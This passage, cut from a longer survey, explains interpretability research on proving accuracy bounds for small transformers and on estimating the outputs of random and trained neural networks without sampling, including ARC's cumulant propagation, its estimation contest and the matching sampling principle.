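|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic, with the score matrix computed in full | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, with a partly multiplied error term | 2²² | 0.675 |
| Sub-cubic, with no multiplication in the error term | 2²¹ | 0.316 |

The last two proofs avoid computing the full score matrix. This saves no computation at such a small size, but their treatment of attention would take less computation in a larger network. The bounds also depend on how well the explanation fits the network. Among networks with the same type of proof, those with a score matrix closer to rank one tended to get higher proven accuracies.

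For longer sequences, of 20 numbers each, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and establishes an average accuracy of 88.4%.

### One error term and its bounds

The score matrix is the product of four matrices: an embedding of the last number, a query matrix, a key matrix and an embedding of the number being scored. The embeddings have 64 rows and 32 columns (one is transposed in the product), and the query and key matrices are 32 × 32. To avoid multiplying the four matrices in full, Gross and colleagues split each one into one or two dominant rank-one parts and a remainder. Expanding the product gives 36 terms. All but one contain a rank-one factor, so they take little computation to evaluate exactly. The last term is the product of the four remainders, whose entries look like draws from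 a normal distribution.

This term matters only through the differences within a row, because they can raise one number's score relative to another's. In the closely studied network, the largest such difference is about 1.85. On the scale of this matrix, raising a number by 1 raises its score by about 7, so the error is worth about a quarter of a step and does little harm. The bounds on it are much larger. In the table, v is the number of possible values, here 64, and d is the length of the vectors, here 32:

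| Method | Result | Equivalent steps | Cost grows like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply out and compare entries | 1.85 | 0.3 | v²d |
| Row differences, after removing more structure | 5.67 | 0.8 | vd² |
| Row differences | 7.94 | 1.1 | vd² |
| Operator norm of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 | vd² |
| Product of four operator norms | 43 | 6 | vd² |
| Recursive row differences | 97 | 14 | vd |
| Product of four Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 390 | vd |

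The row-difference method first multiplies some of the matrices together, leaving a product of two, A and B. The difference between entries i and j in row r of AB is

Aᵣ₁(B₁ᵢ − B₁ⱼ) + … + Aᵣ₃₂(B₃₂,ᵢ − B₃₂,ⱼ).

The method replaces each term with the absolute value of its A entry times the largest difference between any two entries in the corresponding row of B. This keeps the cancellation inside A and B but discards any cancellation among the 32 terms. It also lets each term use a different pair of columns. The resulting bound is 7.94. Removing the two largest components from all four matrices first, and handling them exactly, reduces the bound to 5.67.

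The operator norm bounds the difference between two columns because that difference is the matrix applied to a vector with one entry of +1, one of −1 and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, and the operator norm of the multiplied remainders is about 7.6, so the difference is at most 10.7. This bound keeps all the cancellation from the multiplication, but it covers every direction, and the proof needs only the 2,016 that compare two columns.

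The four operator norms, computed separately, are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, and their product times √2 is about 43. As with the layers of a deep network, this bound allows each matrix's output to point in the direction that the next matrix stretches most.

Recursive row differences avoid matrix multiplication by taking absolute values in each of the first three matrices. The number of operations is then proportional to the total number of entries, 6,144. Each entry of the full product is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 products of four numbers, and this method adds them as if none canceled. If their signs were independent, a typical sum would be about 180 times smaller. The bound is only 52 times the true value, partly because the true value is the largest difference over all rows and pairs of columns.

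An error worth 14 steps makes the proof fail for most sequences, because the prover can then rely on the attention head only if the largest number is well above the others. In a random sequence, the largest number exceeds every other by at least 16 about a third of the time, which roughly accounts for the proven accuracy of 0.316.

The Frobenius norms of the remainders are about 10, 4, 4 and 10, which are well above the operator norms, as with any noise-like matrix. They give a bound of 2,732, which is useless because it corresponds to 390 steps and the numbers span only 63. Most of the loss comes from bounding the matrices separately, since the Frobenius norm of the remainders' product gives a bound of only 17.

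### Is the noise random?

To compare the noise with chance, Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the four remainders with random draws from the same distribution and multiplied the matrices again. Over 100 trials, the largest difference within a row averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. In the trained network it is 1.85, about four standard deviations higher. Draws from a normal distribution gave nearly the same average, so the excess comes from how the trained entries are arranged, not from their sizes.

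The paper reports this test for only one network, but the excess seems to be common. The norms of the remainders vary little between networks, so chance should produce a value of about 1.3 in all of them. The actual values average 1.99, with a standard deviation of 0.68, which is five times the spread in the random trials.

Some of the structure appears to be in the embeddings. Their remainders have an average operator norm of 3.8, compared with about 3.0 for a random 64 × 32 matrix with the same Frobenius norm. The query and key remainders average about 1.5, close to the 1.6 expected by chance.

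Gross and colleagues observe that the errors are larger when both the last number and the number being scored are large. They suggest that the training data causes this. When the largest number is high, it tends to be further from the second largest, so a small error is less likely to change the answer. Training would then do less to remove errors there. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the data.

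The noise is therefore not purely random, but treating it as random still gives a much better estimate than the bounds that are quick to compute. The random estimate is about 30% too low, while the basic row-difference bound is more than four times too high. But the random model's margin of error is unreliable, since the true value is above 1.70, the model's average plus three standard deviations. A better estimate would assume independence and then correct for the larger errors among large numbers.

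### Proofs for other networks

Later studies applied the same approach to networks with ReLU layers, where a prover can't simply multiply all the matrices together. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied transformers that add two numbers modulo 59 using 512 ReLU neurons. It found that the neurons approximate an integral, each contributing a rectangle under a curve. Because the curve's slope is at most 2, the paper could bound every rectangle's error without running the network on all its inputs.

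For the four main frequencies in one network, this gives a bound of 0.48 to 0.70 on the relative error of the integral, while the true error is 0.03 to 0.05. The rectangles are too dense in some places and too sparse in others, and these errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues did not know how to compute this cancellation efficiently, so their bound adds up the sizes of the errors.

In a different task, worst-case bounds came close to the true accuracy. The networks receive two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and must give the result of applying one after the other. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) constructs an ideal network that exactly follows the paper's explanation of the trained one. Because the ideal network is symmetric, running it on one input gives the margin by which the correct answer outscores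 the others on all 14,400 inputs. The proof then bounds how far the trained network's scores can be from the ideal ones, and counts the inputs where this bound is smaller than the margin.

This proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks but guaranteed nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues found that many of these networks had weights that did not fit the explanation. Excluding networks with such weights raised the average guarantee from 50.4% to 91.7%. A proof based on an earlier explanation guaranteed nothing for any of the networks. The bound was thus useful only when the explanation left a small remainder.

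These proofs also required people to work out an explanation for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a more automatic method that uses a crosscoder, a separate network trained to describe the activity in many layers with one set of features. At each layer, the proof multiplies the previous error bound by the layer's Lipschitz constant, then adds a new error, so the bound can grow rapidly with depth. For a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the method gives useful bounds within a single ReLU layer but not for the whole model.

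Some of the new error arises because several features can affect the same neuron. In a standard crosscoder, the strongest feature at a neuron accounts on average for about 30% of the total feature contribution. Adding a training penalty raised this share to 60% and barely reduced how well the crosscoder reproduced the model's activity. The higher share reduces the interactions that a proof has to bound, but the remaining errors are too large for a useful guarantee about the full model.

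Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply neural network verifiers to open language models. They bound how far a layer can differ from a simpler, more interpretable replacement when synonyms replace some of the words in a given sentence. The verifiers can't yet track these word changes through a full model, so Ladner and Althoff construct a new set of possible inputs for each layer. Training the replacement with the verifier in mind reduced the proven error at one layer of GPT-2 by about 90%. The guarantee covers that layer for inputs near given sentences, not the model's overall accuracy.

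### From worst-case to typical-case guarantees

The largest-number task is unusually well suited to proofs. Correct answers are exactly defined, and the inputs are few enough to check one by one. The networks have only one layer, and their error term is easy to compute exactly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and vectors of length 4,096, computing the score matrix would take around ten trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds. The bounds that need less computation become necessary when nonlinear functions separate the matrices and there are too many inputs to run. Gross and colleagues found no way to substantially shorten the part of the proof about copying numbers, even in this simple network.

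Slides from the Topos Institute (2024) list fine-tuning, heuristic arguments and sampling as possible ways to deal with the noise. Gross and colleagues also suggest replacing worst-case assumptions about the unexplained parts with typical-case guarantees, based on the kind of heuristic argument Christiano and colleagues propose. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why random errors don't build up across layers. A typical-case guarantee would not need such a reason, but it could be wrong if the errors had an unnoticed pattern.

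## Estimating the output of wide random networks without a proof

When a prover can't exclude every harmful pattern in a network's noise, we can still estimate the noise's effect, but we then need rules for arguments that fall short of proof. Christiano and colleagues start from the way a computer checks proofs. A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". A heuristic estimator takes a formula for some quantity X and any number of arguments about it, and always returns a number, which is a best guess given those arguments. Christiano and colleagues ask for six properties:

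- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear, so the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- Proofs count as arguments. After a proof that X ≥ 0, the estimate of X can't be negative.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

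They know of no estimator with all six properties. One simple candidate takes the midpoint of the best proven bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything else about them. The products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) all lie between 0 and 1, so this estimator assigns 1/2 to each. The estimates add up to 2, although the products always add up to 1. The presumption of independence assigns 1/4 to each product.

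Christiano and colleagues allow for valid arguments that make the estimate worse. For twin primes up to 100 million, for example, correcting Cramér's model only for parity changes its prediction from 24% too low to 51% too high.

### One missing covariance

In Christiano and colleagues' three-bit circuit, assuming independence gave 30/64 instead of 16/64, and we can trace where the error arises. A circuit with these probabilities takes three fair random bits a, b and c and computes

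p = a AND (b OR c) and q = b AND (a OR c).

Its output is 1 when exactly one of p and q is 1. The bit b OR c is 1 with probability 3/4, so p is 1 with probability 1/2 · 3/4 = 3/8, and so is q. The probability of the output is

P(p) + P(q) − 2P(both).

If p and q were independent, they would both be 1 with probability 9/64, and the output would be 1 with probability 24/64 + 24/64 − 18/64 = 30/64. But p and q are both 1 exactly when a and b are both 1, which has probability 16/64. The correct probability is therefore 24/64 + 24/64 − 32/64 = 16/64.

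The error comes entirely from ignoring the covariance of p and q, which is 16/64 − 9/64 = 7/64. We can therefore improve on the presumption of independence without checking every input, by tracking the covariances between pairs of intermediate values and treating the values as independent in every other respect.

### Passing a distribution through a layer

Wu and colleagues apply this idea to random ReLU networks of width n, with He initialization and independent standard Gaussian inputs. Given a network's weights, they estimate the average of each output over all inputs. Their method, cumulant propagation, starts with a summary of the input distribution and works out how each layer changes that summary, without running the network on any input.

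The version that tracks means and covariances works as follows at width 256:

1. Each input entry has mean 0 and variance 1, and all covariances between entries are 0.
2. Multiplying by a weight matrix W turns the mean vector μ into Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ into WΣWᵀ. In the first layer, each neuron now has variance about 2. The covariance of two neurons is a sum of 256 products of weights, each of size about 2/256 and with a random sign, so it is about 2/√256 = 0.125 in size.
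3. To apply the ReLU, the method treats the neurons as jointly Gaussian with these means and covariances. A one-dimensional integral gives each neuron's new mean, about 0.56, and its new variance, about 0.68.
4. A series gives the new covariances, and the method repeats steps 2 to 4 for the next layer.

The series in step 4 comes from writing ReLU as a combination of Hermite polynomials. For a standard Gaussian z, these are 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on, and no two of them are correlated. If two Gaussian neurons have mean zero, equal variances and covariance C, their covariance after the ReLU is

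c₁²C + c₂²C²/2 + c₃²C³/6 + …

Here c₁, the average slope of ReLU, is 1/2, and c₂ is about 0.28. For C = 0.125, the first term is 0.031 and the second is 0.0006, so Wu and colleagues keep only the first. As the network gets wider, C shrinks and this approximation improves.

A neuron's variance is its covariance with itself, so for variances C is about 2 at every width. The first term of the series would give a variance of 0.5 instead of 0.68, and widening the network would not reduce the error. The method therefore computes the variances separately with an integral.

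### Why the corrections shrink with width

The neurons in the first layer are exactly Gaussian before the ReLU because the inputs are Gaussian. In later layers, each neuron adds up many values that have already passed through a ReLU, so it is only approximately Gaussian. The first-order cumulants of a set of variables are their means, and the second-order ones are their covariances. All higher-order cumulants are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far the neurons are from Gaussian. A single neuron's third cumulant, for example, is the average cube of its deviation from its mean.

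Cumulants of independent terms add. If the neurons in one layer were independent and had third cumulants k₁, …, kₙ, a neuron in the next layer with weights w₁, …, wₙ would have the third cumulant

w₁³k₁ + … + wₙ³kₙ.

Each weight has size about 1/√n, so each term has size about n^(−3/2). The signs of the weights are random, so square-root cancellation gives a total of about √n · n^(−3/2) = 1/n. If all the signs were equal, the total would be about 1/√n.

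The fourth cumulant is a sum of n terms of size 1/n². Each term contains w⁴, which is never negative, so the terms don't cancel and the sum also has size about 1/n. The fifth and sixth cumulants both have size about 1/n². The neurons in a layer are not exactly independent, but Wu and colleagues prove the corresponding rates for networks of any fixed depth if the activation functions are polynomials.

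The method tracks all cumulants up to some order K and drops most of the rest. When K is odd, some cumulants of the next order are too large to ignore because they don't benefit from cancellation, and the method tracks their total as well. With K = 1, for example, it tracks the total variance along with the means. For L hidden layers, the leading costs are:

| Highest order K | Average squared error | Operations |
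|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | 4n²L |
| 2 | 1/n² | 7n³L |
| 3 | 1/n³ | 30n³L² |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | 24n⁴L² |

The error column omits factors that depend on depth. The last two rows use factored cumulants. The third-order cumulants form an array of n³ numbers, but Wu and colleagues found a way to represent them in every layer with only about n² numbers. The computation needed for third-order estimates therefore grows as the same power of n as for covariances.

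Wu and colleagues also tested the method without the separately computed variances and the extra totals. As their analysis predicted, its error stopped falling as the width increased.

### What it means to beat sampling

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on N random inputs and average the results. The errors of the individual runs are independent, so square-root cancellation makes the error of the average shrink in proportion to 1/√N. Making the estimate ten times as accurate therefore takes a hundred times as many runs.

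A method beats sampling if it reaches the same error with less computation. Running a network of width n on one input takes about 2n² operations per layer, so covariance propagation at width 256 takes about as much computation as 900 runs. It beats sampling if its squared error is lower than that of an average over 900 inputs.

For a squared error of ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues' best method is faster by a factor of n, taking time proportional to n/ε², when ε² is at most of order 1/n². Both times grow as 1/ε², so making an estimate ten times as accurate can still take a hundred times as long. The theorem also requires the width to grow as ε shrinks. For a network of fixed width, Wu and colleagues do not know whether a method that avoids sampling can match the speed of sampling as ε approaches zero.

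The tests used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and compared each estimate with an average over 17 billion random inputs. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factored methods beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000. With four hidden layers, they beat it by a factor of 10 to 100 for most budgets. With eight, sampling beat the fourth-order estimate. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

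The method's main weakness is that it becomes less accurate as networks get deeper. Its squared error grows roughly like (L/n)^K, so doubling the depth multiplies the squared error of the fourth-order estimate by about 16, whereas sampling gets no less accurate with depth. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse. The comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time, and Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the methods often take longer than sampling on real hardware because the researchers made little effort to optimize the code.

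### Rare events and training

Sampling is especially weak at estimating small probabilities. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that equals 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. The third-order method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples, and its relative error was below 30% for probabilities around 1 in 570,000. An event that rare fails to appear in 5,695 samples about 99% of the time, so the sampling estimate is usually zero. If the event appears, the estimate is about 100 times too large.

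Cumulant propagation kept beating the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695. For smaller probabilities, no method did much better than guessing zero. One alternative estimated each neuron's mean and variance from samples, then assumed a bell curve. Most of its error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants.

Rare events are the main reason for this research. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic, and gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with probability one in a million, so its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately. This method relies on the events being independent. If they always happened together,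 the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

Cumulant propagation gives an estimate that varies smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can use it to train a network. Wu and colleagues trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16, each with four hidden layers. For 256 steps, they followed the gradient of the estimated average error over all inputs, without drawing samples. The student learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training on random batches of 36 inputs, which took a similar amount of computation.

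They suggest two reasons. Cumulant propagation has good guarantees only for random weights, and training makes the weights less random. The errors may also add up differently over many steps. Sampling errors in different batches are independent, so they partly cancel, while cumulant propagation can make nearly the same error at every step.

### A contest on deeper networks

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a contest to find better methods for estimating the output of random networks. Contestants could use any method, including sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC acknowledges that its own methods break down as depth grows and predicts that the best possible methods will avoid sampling entirely.

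In Phase 1, however, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The networks had width 256 and 32 layers, and the computing budget was enough to run each one on about 65,000 inputs. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes one entry that ran every network on the same fixed set of inputs. Doubling the input of a ReLU network without biases doubles its output, so only the average over directions is hard to estimate. The entry's fixed directions form a 5-design, meaning that averaging any polynomial of degree up to 5 over them gives its exact average over all directions. On 50 public test networks, the entry's mean squared error was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the contest's random-sampling reference.

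These networks were poorly suited to cumulant propagation because their ratio of depth to width was 1/8. For Phase 2, the organizers chose width 1,024 and 16 layers, partly to make such methods more competitive. This lowered the ratio to 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks of width 256 where cumulant propagation beat sampling. AIcrowd still expected the depth to be a challenge. The budget again covered about 65,000 runs, and submissions closed on 17 October.

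### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that sampling never has an inherent advantage over reasoning from a network's structure. Its matching sampling principle covers any architecture, meaning any family of functions with adjustable parameters. ARC expects each architecture to have a single estimator that works for every setting of the parameters, if it is given a suitable explanation at most a constant factor longer than the parameters. In the time it takes to run the network on 1/ε² sampled inputs, the estimator should achieve an average squared error no larger than sampling's.

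The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term for which ARC has no formal definition. Roughly, it has to deduce the answer from the structure of the function instead of generalizing from examples. Suppose a function has 2ⁿ inputs, a crude argument suggests that its average is 0, and it returns 1 on a hundred inputs that we try. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator should return only 100/2ⁿ, because it can't generalize from those inputs to the others. If the function always returns 1, ARC expects a short explanation of this to exist, and the estimator may return 1 once it has that explanation.

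An explanation that just contained the answer would satisfy the principle. To prevent this, ARC gives the function a second, random input called the context and measures the average error over all contexts. A short explanation can't contain the answers for all of them. For random networks, the context is the weights, and there are no other parameters to explain.

The principle requires the estimator only to do as well as sampling, because some quantities have no structure to exploit. Suppose a circuit's output depends on just 10 of its input bits, and the 1,024 possible results look random. The explanation can identify the 10 bits, but the estimator still has to compute the results. If it has time to compute only 512 of them, its error is just somewhat smaller than sampling's. ARC expects larger gains over sampling for trained networks because they have more structure.

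Researchers have found matching estimators for several random problems besides wide networks. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) treats the share of assignments that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula, the permanent of a random matrix, and the share of directions on the positive side of several random planes. For the planes, the method processes one plane at a time, updating a low-degree polynomial that approximates the answer so far. It then computes the polynomial's average exactly. For a random 3-SAT formula, estimating the share of satisfying assignments is much easier than certifying that there are none.

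ARC had made a stronger conjecture, that a mechanistic estimator could always make the sum of its squared errors over all budgets finite. Sampling does not achieve this, because its squared error with N samples is proportional to 1/N, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. A finite sum requires an advantage over sampling that grows roughly like a logarithm. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report a counterexample that an internal OpenAI model found and that they verified in Lean. It disproves a version of the conjecture that counts queries to a random function, and makes the version about computation very likely false.

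The matching sampling principle could still be true, because it requires only doing as well as sampling, and the counterexample rules out only a guarantee of doing better. But the stronger conjecture would have let researchers replace the vague word "mechanistic" with a precise test. Hilton and colleagues now think a simple formal substitute is less likely to exist.

Even where an estimator matches sampling, the two methods offer different guarantees. For a network with outputs between 0 and 1, an average over 10,000 random inputs is within 0.02 of the truth with probability above 99.9%, whatever the weights. The chance of failure comes only from the choice of inputs, so anyone can repeat the test with new ones. Cumulant propagation has a small average squared error over random networks. By Markov's inequality, at most 1% of them have a squared error more than 100 times that average, but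 the theorem doesn't identify which ones, and running the method again on the same network gives the same answer. The theorem gives no guarantee for a trained network.

### Trained networks

Training can make the higher cumulants large. In a random network, each third cumulant is small because a neuron combines many inputs with weights of similar size. If a trained neuron copies one earlier neuron with weight 1, it also copies that neuron's third cumulant, which can have size 1 at any width. More generally, training can produce weights that give many small high-order terms the same sign. ARC therefore does not expect ordinary cumulant propagation to work even for a network with a single wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained.

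ARC proposes giving the estimator advice about which high-order cumulants matter, and updating it after each training step. The advice might describe a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. ARC acknowledges that this doesn't quite work as stated, because a network could begin by scrambling its own weights with a hard-to-reverse function, and the useful structure might then be in the scrambled result.

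The basic principle requires only that a good explanation exist, but an explanation is useful only if someone can find it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a second version in which an algorithm observes the training and builds the explanation as it goes, taking at most a constant multiple of the training time. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the long-term plan to train a model until a robust estimate of how often it would cause a catastrophe is acceptably small. This plan requires an estimator that works on trained networks.

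So far this is difficult even for tiny networks. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), collects trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC studied three recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks read one number at a time and apply the same weights at each step.

The smallest network has 10 parameters and takes two numbers as input. The difference between its two output scores is linear on each of a few wedge-shaped regions of the input plane. In the two regions that contain the line where the inputs are equal, the coefficients of the two inputs match in size to about one part in 2,048. The network's decision boundary therefore almost coincides with that line, which gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. This calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs for similar accuracy.

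ARC also applies a stricter test called surprise accounting, which adds up the bits of information in every check whose result the explanation did not predict. Here the total is about 40 bits, including 22 for the matching coefficients. ARC considers the explanation complete because training plausibly needed about as many bits of selection to find these weights. Checking every linear region of a deep network would take far more bits than the weights contain, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

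The second model has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is correct 98.5% of the time. ARC's researchers roughly matched the efficiency of sampling by using approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region separately.

The researchers have not managed this for the third model, which has 16 neurons, 432 parameters and an accuracy of 95.3% on sequences of ten numbers, though they understand some of it. One neuron approximately stores the largest of the numbers before the latest one, and others compute the maximum with a different number left out. This idea was enough to build a 22-neuron network by hand with 99% accuracy. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained model have dense connections that the researchers can't explain, and the small errors in their approximations add up.

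Sampling avoids this difficulty. Running this model on 10,000 random sequences takes about 29 million multiplications, a fraction of a second on a laptop, and estimates the model's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC has posed an open challenge to match sampling's performance with an estimate computed from the weights. To rule out lucky guesses, it suggests adding noise to the weights and measuring the estimate's average error over many noisy copies of the model.
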